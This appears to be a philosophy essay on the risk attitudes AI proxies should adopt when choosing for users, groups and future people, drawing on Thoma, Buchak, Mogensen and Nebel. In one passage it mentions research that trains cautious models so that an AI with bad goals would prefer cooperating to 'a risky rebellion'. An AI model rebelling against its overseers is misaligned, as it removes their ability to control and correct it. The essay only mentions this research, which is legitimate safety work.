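In Thoma's main example, an automated rescue centre can send a team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team is certain to save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, so a risk-neutral centre would choose it. Thoma thinks many human coordinators would send the team to the first accident to be sure of saving someone, and sees nothing irrational or immoral in that.

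Suppose a designer must settle a hundred such choices at once, all in the same way, and the outcomes are independent. Always going to the first accident saves exactly 100 people, while always going to the second saves 150 on average and fewer than 100 only if the team succeeds 33 times or fewer. The chance of that is about 0.04% (Thoma says it is less than 0.5%). Rejecting a policy that will almost certainly save more people seems unreasonably cautious, so the designer should make the centre risk-neutral in each choice.

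Thoma's other example is a self-driving car approaching someone stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. A cautious driver might stay in lane to rule out two deaths. But over 100,000 such incidents, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. The chance that changing lanes would kill more than 250 is only 0.7%.

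The reasoning resembles Zhao's argument about the avalanche, except that Thoma's designer actually chooses for a long series of cases, which Zhao's rescuer only had to imagine.

### Ten thousand coin tosses

The same thing happens with money. Suppose an assistant can accept a coin toss that loses 1 or gains 3. The toss gains 1 on average, but under Buchak's default it is worth −1 + 4/6 = −0.33, so an assistant using that default refuses it. The next table shows the combined results of many independent tosses. The last column applies the default, with the function p^2.585, to the total.

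| Number of tosses | Average total | Chance of an overall loss | Value of the total under the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | −0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 25% | +0.01 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.5% | +5.3 |
| 100 | 100 | about 1 in 11 million | +85 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | practically zero | +9,850 |

With 10,000 tosses, the total is positive if more than a quarter of them win. About half will win, give or take one or two percentage points, so the total will almost certainly be between 9,500 and 10,500, compared with 0 if the assistant refuses every toss.

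The table also shows that the designer can accept the tosses without giving up the default if she applies it to their total. Two tosses together are acceptable even under the default, though barely. As with the pension saver's forty years, the answer depends on how many choices the proxy considers together.

The argument needs more repetitions when the bolder option is only slightly better. Thoma also considers a version of the rescue case in which the second accident offers only a 34% chance of saving three people, or 1.02 on average. Over a hundred rescues, the bold policy would still have about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the cautious one. It would take about 27,000 rescues to reduce that chance to 1%. A company with millions of users may well make that many similar choices, but a regional rescue service won't.

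### Who receives the total?

If all the tosses belong to one user, she receives the total herself, so she has a good reason to want a nearly risk-neutral assistant. Thoma accepts this for choices that an individual faces very often. In the flight example from the previous section, a non-refundable ticket saves $100 if the user travels and loses $300 if he cancels. With a 15% chance of cancelling, an assistant following the default chose the refundable ticket. A user who books twenty such flights a year would save an average of $800 a year with non-refundable tickets, with a 7% chance of being worse off in any one year. Over five years, the chance of being worse off falls to about 0.3%. If the assistant applies the default to the whole year's flights together, it values the non-refundable tickets at $320 more than the refundable ones.

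If 10,000 users have one toss each, about 5,000 of them lose 1. The total is still about 10,000, but no single user receives it, and each user has an even chance of losing regardless of how many other users there are. Buchak's reply about the HIV volunteers, that nobody experiences the average, applies here too.

The rescue case is more favourable to Thoma's designer. If local residents are equally likely to be in any position at either accident, the bolder policy gives each of them a better chance of rescue. Each resident either lives or dies, so a greater chance of living is better under every risk function. The coordinator is cautious in this example because she wants to avoid saving nobody, but even the most cautious resident would want her to go to the second accident, unless he knew he was more likely to be in the first.

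When the stakes are money, the developer can sometimes share the total gain so that every user benefits. She could buy the $300 non-refundable ticket for every user, charge each an extra $50, and return the $300 to anyone who cancels. At a 15% chance of cancelling, the refunds would cost her $45 per user on average. This arrangement is worth $35 more than the refundable ticket to a risk-neutral user and about $16 more to a user with the default attitude. Pooling the risk lets the assistant buy the cheaper ticket without exposing cautious users to a gamble they dislike, though some people may cancel more readily once they are sure of a refund.

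Years of life can't be pooled like this. Suppose a medical system chooses for 10,000 patients like the one in Thoma's earlier case, without knowing their attitudes to risk. With the safe treatment, each patient loses two years of life, or 20,000 in total. With the other treatment, each has a 10% chance of losing eighteen years. The total loss is then about 18,000 years, and the chance that it exceeds 20,000 is far less than 0.1%. But about 1,000 patients lose eighteen years each, and they don't benefit from the two years that each of the other 9,000 keeps. The near-certainty of a better total doesn't answer their complaint. To justify the bolder treatment, the designer would have to argue that gains to some people can outweigh larger losses to others, which is a moral claim that the arithmetic doesn't establish.

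### When copies fail together

The calculations so far assume that one bad result doesn't make another more likely. This may not be true for copies of one system. If every copy puts its user's savings in the same fund, all the users lose when the fund falls. Copies can also share a mistake about the odds. If the coin tosses really have a 20% chance of winning instead of 50%, repeating them 10,000 times makes an overall loss almost certain, and that loss will be about 2,000.

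Identical choices alone don't have this effect. If ten thousand assistants all buy non-refundable tickets, the users who cancel will mostly do so for unrelated reasons. But a pandemic could make nearly all the users cancel at once, and the developer's $50 charges would then cover only a sixth of the refunds.

The next table shows how much this matters. Suppose there is some chance that a shared flaw makes all 10,000 tosses lose. Otherwise the tosses are independent, and each wins more than half the time, so its overall chance of winning is still even.

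| Chance that every toss loses | Average total | Value of the total under the default |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | +9,850 |
| 5% | 10,000 | +8,310 |
| 20% | 10,000 | +3,960 |
| 40% | 10,000 | −1,130 |
| 50% | 10,000 | −3,330 |

At 5%, the designer can no longer say that the bolder setting will almost certainly do better, and adding users doesn't help. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai make a similar point about AI safety measures in an abstract in *Agentic AI* (Zhang, Pengelly and colleagues, 2025). If ten measures always fail together, they protect no better than one.

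Yet even a designer who follows the default accepts the tosses until the chance of a shared failure reaches about 35%. Correlation alone is therefore a weaker objection than it may seem, at least for a designer who cares only about the total. The objection becomes much stronger if a shared failure is worse than the same number of separate ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance that every copy fails at once, and that each user then loses 10 instead of 1, perhaps because the copies all try to sell the same shares. The average total is still +5,500, so a risk-neutral designer accepts. Under the default, the total is valued at about −2,900, so a designer who follows it refuses. In effect, the designer now faces a single large gamble. Good and bad results no longer average out, so the reason for ignoring risk no longer applies, and she may reasonably be cautious on behalf of all the users together.

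Clatterbuck and colleagues think such effects are likely in some settings. Automated systems are fast and numerous and often behave alike, and markets dominated by high-speed trading have already had sudden crashes. They also worry that a few models will make decisions that millions of people used to make separately. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* gives some support to this worry. People's attitudes to risk range from extreme caution to great boldness, but the models in the study fell in a narrow band near the human average. If models replace human investors, fewer cautious people may be left to limit the damage when a popular gamble fails.

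### Thoma's response

Thoma (2021), in *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf*, doesn't choose one view for all cases. She calls the choice hard and says the right answer may vary with the context. But she denies that a designer can avoid the problem by saying that the system represents everyone. The designer has to decide whether to evaluate one choice or many before working out which setting is best.

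One argument for the low-level view is that reasonable people disagree about risk, so governments and companies should leave such decisions to individuals where they can. Users could then choose their own risk settings. If that isn't possible, Thoma suggests Buchak's default as an attractive way to choose for users whose attitudes are unknown. Another argument is that users are closer to any harm and may feel responsible for what their car or assistant does, which is a burden when they neither controlled the choice nor would have made it. The drawback of the low-level view is that a designer may have to choose a setting that she knows will almost certainly lead to more deaths.

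In favor of the high-level view, Thoma points out that designers do decide many cases at once. Luck also partly determines whose car gets into a dangerous situation. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin conclude from this that all users of a type of car should share responsibility, and Thoma adds that one could instead assign it to the manufacturer. But the high-level view gives companies and governments control over choices that individuals used to make, and the results will sometimes conflict with what those people would choose even after careful thought.

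This also makes it harder to say that designers and users share responsibility. If cautious cars cause more deaths overall, a designer who was trying to copy her users' attitudes can object to being blamed for the higher total. A user who would never have gambled can also object to being blamed when a risk-neutral system saves nobody but could have saved one person for certain.

If the better total is decisive, Thoma's argument applies to users who have said they are cautious as well as to those whose attitudes are unknown. An assistant would then have to try restaurant A for Kate at even odds, although she has asked it to book B. That is a good reason to limit the argument. The total may help a designer choose a setting for people who haven't expressed a view, but a better average for other diners doesn't justify making Kate risk going hungry.

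### Are AI systems already risk-neutral?

Thoma observes that the standard way of designing artificial agents already leads to the high-level answer, risk neutrality. Designers score each result by how good it is, then program or train the agent to maximize the expected score. Unless they build caution into the scores, the agent will be risk-neutral, even if no one has considered whether it should be.

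Recent language models often choose in a nearly risk-neutral way. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered nine models a choice between a certain number of tokens and an even-odds gamble worth 10 tokens on average. They measured the amount at which each model switched to the certain option when the tokens were for itself, another AI or a human. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at about 9.5 in all three cases, which in this test amounts to risk neutrality. Five of the nine models switched at different amounts for different recipients, and all five were at least as cautious for a human as for themselves or another AI. Kimi K3 switched at 9.6 for itself and 7.8 for a human, and Claude Opus 5 at 9.1 and 8.0. Someone following Buchak's default would switch at 3.3 for a coin toss between 20 tokens and nothing, so even the most cautious of these models was much closer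 to neutrality than to the default.

Four leading models also became more cautious as the average value of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, gave up about 10% of the average value for certainty at $10 and 24% at $10 million. This is roughly the opposite of what follows from the argument from many choices for a large fund that can spread its money over many independent investments. It also means a company can't rely on a trial with small sums to predict how a model will treat large ones.

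A developer can try to give a model a particular attitude to risk. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models to behave like an agent that values an even chance of $100 at about $38. They wanted AI systems to be cautious about their own resources, so that a system with bad goals would prefer a modest payment for cooperating to a risky rebellion. The training worked best on two models from Google's Gemma family, but even in those the caution carried over only weakly to decisions about a user's money. A developer who wants a model to apply a particular attitude to risk when choosing for users would therefore have to train and test for that separately.

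### How often, and for how many?

Clatterbuck and colleagues give a different reason to expect more neutral choices. Many people would refuse a single coin toss to win $1,000 or lose $750, but would accept a hundred of them. The average gain is $125 a toss (they give it as $250), and the chance of an overall loss after a hundred is about 7%. If AI agents let people make important choices far more often, even cautious people may come to act more like expected-utility maximizers. This supports a neutral setting from the user's own point of view, provided the additional choices are hers and she can afford a run of early losses.

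Clatterbuck and colleagues also warn that if many bold agents enter a market, they may drive up prices and force cautious people to take risks they dislike in order to keep up. They compare this to a road where everyone drives 20 miles an hour over the limit and a careful driver has to speed to be safe. A designer adding up the results of many separate choices would miss this harm if she assumed that her agents had no effect on anyone else.

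In a student thesis at Princeton, Zhou (2026), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others*, makes the right attitude depend on how often a choice recurs and how many people it affects. Zhou applies the framework to the regulation of AI used in therapy. When patients' attitudes to risk are known, the decision-maker must defer to them. When they are unknown, there are three cases:

| Kind of choice | Attitude to use |
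|---|---|
| Rare, affecting few people | Any permissible attitude |
| Rare, affecting many people | A cautious one |
| Frequent | Maximize expected utility |

This means the argument from many choices does not apply to patients like Kate who have stated their attitude to risk, and it allows for caution about a rare decision that could harm everyone at once. But applying it requires deciding whether to count how often the system makes a choice or how often each patient faces it. The medical system that chooses for 10,000 patients makes the choice often, while each patient faces it once. The system must use the treatment that makes about 1,000 of them lose eighteen years each if its own frequency counts, but it may give them all the safe treatment if the patient's frequency counts.

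## Choosing for a group whose members bear different risks

Buchak worded the Risk Principle for decisions made for one individual, but proxies often choose for several people. Such a choice can be risky for each person without being risky for the group. Mogensen gives an example with two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who each have a welfare of 5. A proxy can leave things as they are or toss a coin to decide which of them gets 11 and which gets 0.

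| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | Afryea 5, Beom-seok 5 | Afryea 5, Beom-seok 5 |
| Toss the coin | Afryea 11, Beom-seok 0 | Afryea 0, Beom-seok 11 |

Suppose the proxy knows that both people have the risk function r(p) = p². Each values a half chance of 11 at 0.25 × 11 = 2.75, far less than the 5 they have now, so both want her to leave things as they are. But the toss is certain to raise their total welfare from 10 to 11, because one person wins exactly when the other loses. A developer with many users needs thousands of independent choices to make a total even nearly certain.

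### Two orders of adding up

The proxy can combine the group members' interests in two ways. She can add up everyone's welfare in each possible outcome and then evaluate the gamble over those totals. Or she can first work out what each option is worth to each person, given that person's attitude to risk, and then add up those values.

| | Across people first | Across outcomes first |
|---|---|---|
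| Leave things as they are | 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Toss the coin | 11 | 2.75 + 2.75 = 5.5 |

The order of aggregation makes no difference if both people are risk-neutral. Each values the toss at 5.5, so the sum is 11 either way. If they are cautious, the order can matter more than how cautious they are. Suppose the proxy knows nothing about their attitudes to risk and uses Buchak's default for both, with r(0.5) = 1/6. If she aggregates across outcomes first, she must refuse the toss unless the winner would get more than 30, so she would turn down a guaranteed rise in total welfare from 10 to 29. If she aggregates across people first, she must accept the toss whenever the winner would get more than 10.

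With money, she could often avoid the problem by making the winner share. If every unit were equally valuable, each person would get 5.5 for certain, which both prefer to 5. She can't do this when the 11 stands for a cure or extra years of life.

### When everyone prefers an option that is sure to be worse

Two plausible conditions conflict in the example. Under ex ante Pareto, if everyone affected prefers one gamble to another before the outcome is known, the chooser should prefer it too. Under statewise dominance, if one option leads to a better outcome than another however things turn out, the chooser should prefer it.

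In 2020, Simon Blessenohl argued that people's different attitudes to risk can force a choice between these conditions. In *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022), Pietro Cibinel describes this as a choice we sometimes seem forced to make between an act that everyone likes less and an act that is sure to turn out worse. Nebel's *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) shows that the same conflict arises even when everyone has the same attitude to risk.

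One could reply that total welfare doesn't determine which outcome is better. Perhaps 5 each is better than 11 and 0, because it is more equal or because the worse-off person matters more. Mogensen therefore adapts an example of Nebel's in which this reply doesn't help. The example combines the two choices in Allais's puzzle, with the outcomes decided by drawing one of a hundred numbered tickets. Afryea and Beom-seok start with nothing, and each person's welfare is the square root of their wealth in millions of dollars. The last column gives the value of each gamble to someone with r(p) = p².

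| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $1m | $5m | $0 | 0.992 |
| Gamble B | $1m | $1m | $1m | 1 |
| Gamble C | $0 | $5m | $0 | 0.022 |
| Gamble D | $0 | $1m | $1m | 0.012 |

Like most people in experiments, Afryea and Beom-seok prefer B to A and C to D. The proxy must choose between two plans. Plan 1 gives gamble A to Afryea and D to Beom-seok, while Plan 2 gives B to Afryea and C to Beom-seok.

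| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1: Afryea (gamble A) | $1m | $5m | $0 |
| Plan 1: Beom-seok (gamble D) | $0 | $1m | $1m |
| Plan 2: Afryea (gamble B) | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Plan 2: Beom-seok (gamble C) | $0 | $5m | $0 |

Both of them prefer Plan 2. But whichever ticket is drawn, the two plans pay out the same two sums and differ at most in who gets which. Anyone who thinks it doesn't matter who gets which sum must regard the outcomes as equally good, however much they care about equality.

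Suppose Plan 2 also lowers each person's welfare by 0.005, whatever happens. Both still prefer it, because its advantage before this reduction was about 0.008 for Afryea and about 0.010 for Beom-seok. But every possible outcome of Plan 2 is now worse than the corresponding outcome of Plan 1. The proxy must either override a preference both people share or choose a plan that is sure to turn out worse.

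The conflict arises because, in risk-weighted expected utility, how much one ticket matters depends on what the others pay. Ticket 100 is the only one that could deprive Afryea of an otherwise certain million. Beom-seok will probably get nothing under either plan, so one more losing ticket matters little to him compared with the chance of a bigger prize. Plan 2 gives each of them the kind of gamble they prefer, but a list of who ends up with what doesn't show this advantage.

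Expected utility theory rules out the Allais preferences, so people who follow it would not create this particular conflict. In *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023) use weak dominance conditions covering both uncertainty and people, together with some other axioms, to derive the view that one should maximize expected total welfare. On that view, the proxy tosses the coin for Afryea and Beom-seok without considering how either feels about risk.

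Another response is to keep both conditions and give up the idea that only welfare makes outcomes better or worse. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, imagines two patients with a moderate illness. One medicine will cure one of them and leave the other ill, and each patient is equally likely to be cured. A second medicine will give both a partial recovery. Respect for the patients' autonomy favours the first medicine if both like risk and the second if both dislike it. The possible levels of welfare are the same in either case. So if the better medicine must also have the better outcome, the value of that outcome depends partly on the patients' attitudes to risk.

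Cibinel proves that views of this kind either neglect welfare in an important way or give some people's welfare priority because of their attitudes to risk even when nothing is uncertain. On a view of the second kind, a doctor with one dose and two equally ill patients might have to choose between them based on which is more cautious, although either would certainly recover with the dose. A difference in caution seems a poor reason to leave one of them ill.

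### Which order fits the Risk Principle?

Mogensen points out that the Risk Principle, as worded, doesn't cover groups, but argues that the reasons behind it clearly favour aggregating across outcomes first. One of those reasons is the no-fault test, which rules out choices that a reasonable person could reject as too risky. Afryea and Beom-seok would both reject the coin toss, so a proxy who tosses the coin can't justify it to either of them by saying they would have accepted it.

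Buchak's argument from complaints supports the same order. If the proxy tosses the coin, the loser has 0 instead of 5. If she doesn't, the person who would have won has 5 instead of 11. The second shortfall is larger (6 rather than 5), but the first falls on someone worse off, and it is the stronger complaint if each unit of it counts more than 1.2 times as much as a unit of the second. If both people were risk-neutral, she could tell the loser that he would have wanted the toss himself, but someone with r(p) = p² would not have wanted it.

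This makes the Risk Principle hard to combine with consequentialism, the view that what we ought to do depends only on the value of outcomes. As the two plans show, a proxy who follows everyone's attitude to risk must sometimes prefer an option that doesn't lead to better outcomes. Mogensen thinks the principle belongs more naturally in a Kantian theory, on which an act must be justifiable to each person. That seems right, and it means a utilitarian can't appeal to respect for people's attitudes to risk while holding that only total wellbeing matters.

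Choosing this order doesn't settle what to do when people disagree. If Afryea were risk-neutral and Beom-seok had r(p) = p², the toss would be worth 0.5 to her and −2.25 to him. Adding these values favours leaving things as they are, but with enough people like Afryea and a suitable gamble, their gains would outweigh his loss. If he could veto any risk he might reasonably reject, the number of people like Afryea wouldn't matter.

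### One attitude for a whole group

Some philosophers propose a single attitude to risk for the group. Richard Pettigrew, whose view Mogensen discusses, would average the members' risk functions and give more weight to cautious members:

r_G(p) = λ₁r₁(p) + λ₂r₂(p) + … + λₙrₙ(p)

The weights λ add up to 1, and more risk-avoidant members get greater weights. Tobey Scharding favours the average attitude. Ittay Nissan-Rozen and Jonathan Fiat argue for one shared attitude to risk.

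Suppose ten people own a fund together and all gain or lose the same amount. Nine are risk-neutral and one has Buchak's default attitude. Their manager can accept a gamble with an even chance that each of them loses 1.

| Attitude the manager uses | r(0.5) | Gain needed to justify risking a loss of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk neutrality | 0.5 | more than 1 |
| Plain average | 0.47 | more than 1.14 |
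| Average that counts the cautious member five times | 0.38 | more than 1.63 |
| The most cautious member's attitude | 0.17 | more than 5 |

The plain average is well justified here because, when everyone faces the same gamble, averaging the risk functions gives the same answer as averaging the values that members put on the gamble. The manager therefore respects each person's attitude equally. Pettigrew's weights give the cautious member more influence without letting him decide for everyone. The European guidance allows an adviser to follow the more conservative partner when a couple disagrees, which corresponds to the last row.

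The manager can't settle this by following the Risk Principle and deferring to known attitudes. If the possible gain is 2, nine members want the gamble and one doesn't. Under Buchak's rule for individuals, the manager should accept it for the nine and refuse it for the tenth, but she can't do both. Buchak's claim that a majority can't settle which risks a proxy may take is much less persuasive here than in the shoulder case, where the majority were strangers with nothing at stake.

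A group attitude works less well when members bear different risks. Pettigrew would use it to evaluate gambles over total welfare, and in Mogensen's first example, tossing the coin guarantees a total of 11. A certain 11 is worth 11 under every risk function, so the proxy must toss the coin even though both members are cautious. Giving cautious members more weight doesn't change this, because the weights protect the group against a low total rather than protecting members against their own risks.

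Pettigrew accepts this result. According to Mogensen, Pettigrew replies that anyone who values outcomes by their total welfare and wants the best outcome must toss the coin, since that is certain to do better. He adds that expected utility theory can also require a proxy to override a unanimous preference when people disagree about the odds. Suppose Afryea is 90% sure that a coin will land heads and Beom-seok is 90% sure that it will land tails. Each would give up a certain 5 for a prize of 8 if the side they expect came up, because each expects 7.2 from the bet. But only one of them can win, so their total would fall from 10 to 8.

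This reply is a good defence of maximizing total welfare, but it doesn't refute Mogensen's objection that Pettigrew can't justify the coin toss as a way of respecting people's attitudes to risk.

If all members shared one attitude to risk, they wouldn't disagree about which risks to take, but ex ante Pareto could still conflict with dominance. The conflict arises in both of Mogensen's examples, even though Afryea and Beom-seok have the same attitude. If the proxy judges outcomes by total welfare, the shared attitude would have to be risk neutrality to remove the conflict, and she would then override people who are in fact cautious. If she doesn't know anyone's attitude and assigns everyone Buchak's default, the conflict remains.

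### From cautious choices to priority for the worse off

Buchak developed the Risk Principle as part of an argument about justice. The argument uses a thought experiment in which people choose how to distribute benefits from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which member of society they will be. The economist John Harsanyi assumed that they would think themselves equally likely to be anyone and would maximize expected utility, which leads to utilitarianism. The philosopher John Rawls denied that they could assign such probabilities, and argued that they would choose the arrangement best for the worst-off.

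Buchak accepts Harsanyi's equal probabilities but assumes that people maximize risk-weighted expected utility. Since attitudes to risk differ, she needs one attitude for everyone behind the veil, which she takes from the Risk Principle. Those choosing don't know which person they are choosing for, so they should use the most cautious reasonable attitude. She calls the resulting theory relative prioritarianism. It counts everyone's interests but gives more weight to those of the relatively worse off.

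Buchak's start-up example can also describe a society. Suppose 20% of people have a life worth 1, 50% a life worth 4, 29% a life worth 6 and 1% a life worth 7. Average welfare is 4.01, so a utilitarian slightly prefers this society to one in which everyone has 4. With the function p^2.585, Buchak's theory values the unequal society at only about 2.8. If society consists of two equal halves and the transfer doesn't change which half is better off, the theory supports taking 20 from each person in the better-off half to give 10 to each person in the worse-off half, but not taking 2,000 to give 10.

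The argument also offers an explanation of why people are more willing to accept risk in their own lives than inequality in society. People may decide how cautious to be when choosing for themselves, but a just distribution must follow the default, which is more cautious than most people are. Buchak thinks this explanation lends some support to the Risk Principle. If so, objections to the argument about justice could weaken the case for the principle.

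### Objections to the veil

Nebel objects that someone who chooses this way behind the veil can violate ex ante Pareto and dominance at once. Suppose Cat and Dan each give the worse of two equally likely results three times the weight of the better one. Suppose also that, in judging whether a distribution is just, we give the worse-off of two people three times the weight of the better-off. There are two equally likely states of the world.

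| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy X | Cat 32, Dan 32 | Cat 56, Dan 24 |
| Policy Y | Cat 24, Dan 32 | Cat 56, Dan 32 |
| Policy Z | Cat 52, Dan 24 | Cat 24, Dan 52 |

Someone behind the veil doesn't know which state is actual or whether she is Cat or Dan, so each policy gives her four equally likely results. Nebel weights these results 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, from worst to best. She then values X and Y at 30 and Z at 31, so she chooses Z. But X leads to a better distribution than Z in both states, valued at 32 instead of 31. Cat and Dan also both prefer Y to Z, because each values Y at 32 and Z at 31. She overlooks both facts because, behind the veil, she can't distinguish being worse off than someone else from being worse off than she might have been.

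Dropping the veil doesn't solve the problem. Nebel considers a chooser who judges the distribution in each state and then applies the same caution to the gamble over those judgements. Suppose she can replace Policy X with one under which Cat gets 32 and Dan 28 in the first state, and Cat gets 60 and Dan 32 in the second. Everyone should prefer the new policy, whatever their attitude to risk, because Cat gets 32 or 60 instead of 32 or 56, and Dan gets 28 or 32 instead of 24 or 32. But the chooser values X at 32 and the new policy at only 31.5, because she is cautious about its value to society varying between 29 and 39, which is a risk that no individual faces.

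If she instead works out what each policy is worth to Cat and to Dan and then gives priority to the worse-off person, she respects unanimous preferences but violates dominance. She prefers Policy Y to the new policy because Policy Y is worth 32 to each of them, while the new policy is worth 39 to Cat and 29 to Dan. Yet the new policy leads to a better distribution in both states. If she could find out which state is actual by turning over a napkin, she would then choose the new policy whatever she found. Under her rule, she should therefore refuse to look, even if the information were free.

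Nebel concludes that the veil is a poor foundation for Buchak's theory of justice, without claiming to refute either that theory or risk-weighted expected utility. The argument does not refute the Risk Principle for individuals either. The shoulder case involves only one person, so a proxy who uses ice does not override a unanimous group or make an unfair distribution. But the principle loses some of the support that Buchak hoped to get from justice. Her reasons are also in tension, because justifying a choice to each person seems to require respecting preferences that everyone shares, which the veil can override.

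In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) criticizes the assumption of equal probabilities, but only for the question of how society's basic institutions should distribute rights, opportunities, income and wealth. To calculate their chances, people behind the veil would have to know how large each social class would be under each theory of justice. Those sizes depend on wages, technology, tastes and much else that varies between societies, and Weithman doubts that anyone could know them in advance.

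In 2023 Buchak replied to this kind of worry by supposing that we could know, for instance, that some arrangement always puts 60% of people in the upper class. She saw no reason to exclude such knowledge, since it wouldn't tempt anyone to favour themselves. Weithman answers that basic principles of justice must do more than avoid favouritism. If people chose a principle because of the classes their own society would produce, they couldn't use it to criticize the features of that society that produce those classes, such as unequal power in the labour market.

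Even if Weithman is right, his argument doesn't refute the Risk Principle, because he sets aside the premise that depends on it. He also allows that Buchak's framework may suit narrower questions, such as how to distribute scarce medical resources.

In *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Stefánsson (2019) argues that aversion to unknown odds is a form of risk aversion and can be reasonable, which bears on the principle. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, while another has either two heads or two tails and nobody knows which. Many people would pay more to bet on the fair coin, although they think heads is equally likely with both. Stefánsson takes up Buchak's idea that people behind the veil should be cautious, and assumes they are averse to unknown odds too. From this he derives a form of egalitarianism instead of relative prioritarianism.

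A proxy for one person faces the same question. In the shoulder case, Buchak stipulates that a spasm and a pulled muscle are equally likely, but a real proxy may have no idea of the odds. If a reasonable person could dislike that uncertainty, the most cautious reasonable attitude should include that dislike, which a risk function doesn't represent. The default would then be incomplete, and perhaps not cautious enough.

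### Buchak's 2026 account

In her July 2026 talk, Buchak connected making risky choices for another person with distributing benefits among people. She began with choices made mainly for the sake of others, such as which charity to support or which policy to vote for. She then set out several versions of the connection, including one she prefers.

Her 2017 article already shows how the connection can work with different default attitudes to risk. A risk-neutral default leads to utilitarianism, maximin leads to Rawls's concern for the worst-off alone, and a moderately cautious default leads to moderate priority for the worse off. Someone could accept such a connection but reject the figure of five to one.

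The connection can also resolve the conflict in the coin toss. If the worse-off of two people counts five times as much as the better-off, an outcome where one has 11 and the other has 0 is worth 11/6, or about 1.8 per person, compared with 5 if the proxy leaves things as they are. The toss is then certain to lead to a worse outcome, and both people would also refuse it. Nebel noticed the same agreement in a similar case.

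Giving priority to the worse-off person doesn't resolve the conflict in the example with the hundred tickets. The two plans always lead to the same pair of sums there, so they are equally good however much priority that person has. If Plan 2 also reduces each person's sum by 0.005, a proxy guided by any impartial theory of distribution must regard all its outcomes as worse, even though Afryea and Beom-seok both still want it. To cover such cases, a unified account needs a rule for when a proxy may override a preference that everyone shares.

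## Climate policy and people not yet born

A government that sets climate policy chooses partly for people who won't be born for decades, and it can't ask them how much risk they would accept. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak argues that it should therefore assume the most cautious reasonable attitude for all of them. There is only one climate, so the government can't rely on good and bad results averaging out over many similar choices.

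The Risk Principle covers choices for one individual, so Buchak needs a further step to reach a policy for everyone. She assigns the default attitude to each future person and then combines their preferences with those of people alive now. One method would let anyone veto a risk they might not accept. Buchak sees some merit in this but worries that it ignores bolder people. Her argument needs only the weaker premise that if one group is larger than another and has more at stake, its preferences must count for at least as much. She also assumes that the interests of people living in the next 200 years or so matter about as much as ours. Her conclusion, the Future Risk-Avoidance Principle, is that when the largest effects of a decision fall on a large group of future people, the chooser should give proportionally much more weight to the worse consequences than to the better ones.

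Buchak argues that present people's attitudes to risk are not a good enough guide to those of their descendants. A small group can decide for a larger one, she says, if the larger group has authorized it or if the small group is a representative sample. Future people have authorized nobody, and she sees no good reason to think that they will feel about risk as we do.

### How much is a precaution worth?

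Buchak compares an industrious policy, which allows any level of emissions, with a precautionary one, which limits them. The chance of six degrees of warming is 5% under the industrious policy and 1% under the precautionary one. Under either policy, that warming would be worth −10,000 to each future person and −1,000 to each present person. If there is no noticeable warming, everyone gets 500 under the industrious policy and 0 under the precautionary one. The next table uses the function p^2.585 for the default attitude to risk.

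| | Industrious policy | Precautionary policy |
|---|---|---|
| Present person, risk-neutral | +425 | −10 |
| Future person, risk-neutral | −25 | −100 |
| Future person, default attitude | −804 | −256 |

If everyone is risk-neutral, everyone prefers the industrious policy. If future people have the default attitude to risk, each prefers the precaution by almost 550. No present person prefers the industrious policy by more than 500, whatever their attitude to risk. So if we add up these values, the precaution is better overall when there are at least as many future people as present ones.

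The case for the precaution doesn't always need such an extreme default. A future person would want the precaution if he gave the worse half of the outcomes 1.3 times the weight of the better half. To outweigh an equal number of risk-neutral present people, future people would have to give the worse half about 3.9 times the weight. If there are twice as many future people as present people, about 2.3 times is enough.

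A precaution can also sacrifice too much. The next table varies the chance of disaster under the industrious policy and keeps the other numbers fixed. For each chance, it shows the largest benefit a future person would give up in the good case to reduce that chance to 1%.

| Chance of disaster without the precaution | Most a risk-neutral person would give up | Most a person with the default attitude would give up |
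|---|---|---|
| 2% | 102 | 266 |
| 5% | 421 | 1,125 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 2,794 |

At a 5% chance, the default justifies a cost of 500, but risk neutrality doesn't. Neither attitude justifies that cost at a 2% chance. The limits are lower when present people share the cost. If there are as many present people as future people, and the present people are all risk-neutral, the limit in the 5% row falls from 1,125 to about 560.

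These limits depend on the shape of the risk function as well as on the five-to-one figure. Spreading the extra weight evenly over the worse half of the outcomes would lower the limit of 1,125 to about 730. For climate policy, the important question is how much weight a reasonable person could give to an unlikely disaster, but Buchak's rough estimate was for the worse half as a whole.

### The Precautionary Principle

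Governments have often included a Precautionary Principle in treaties and environmental policies. Its weak form holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off precautions. Its strong form requires serious precautions whenever we can't rule out serious environmental harm. Buchak accepts much of what the strong form recommends and offers her rule as a better justification.

Critics object that the strong form has no good justification. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks it bases policy on people's irrational habit of noticing how bad a harm would be and neglecting how unlikely it is. Buchak agrees that people are bad at estimating probabilities, but denies that it is irrational to give an unlikely disaster more weight than its probability. The philosopher Martin Peterson has proved that the principle conflicts with several widely accepted rules of choice. Buchak's rule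 satisfies them as long as every shift of probability from a bad outcome to a good one counts as an improvement.

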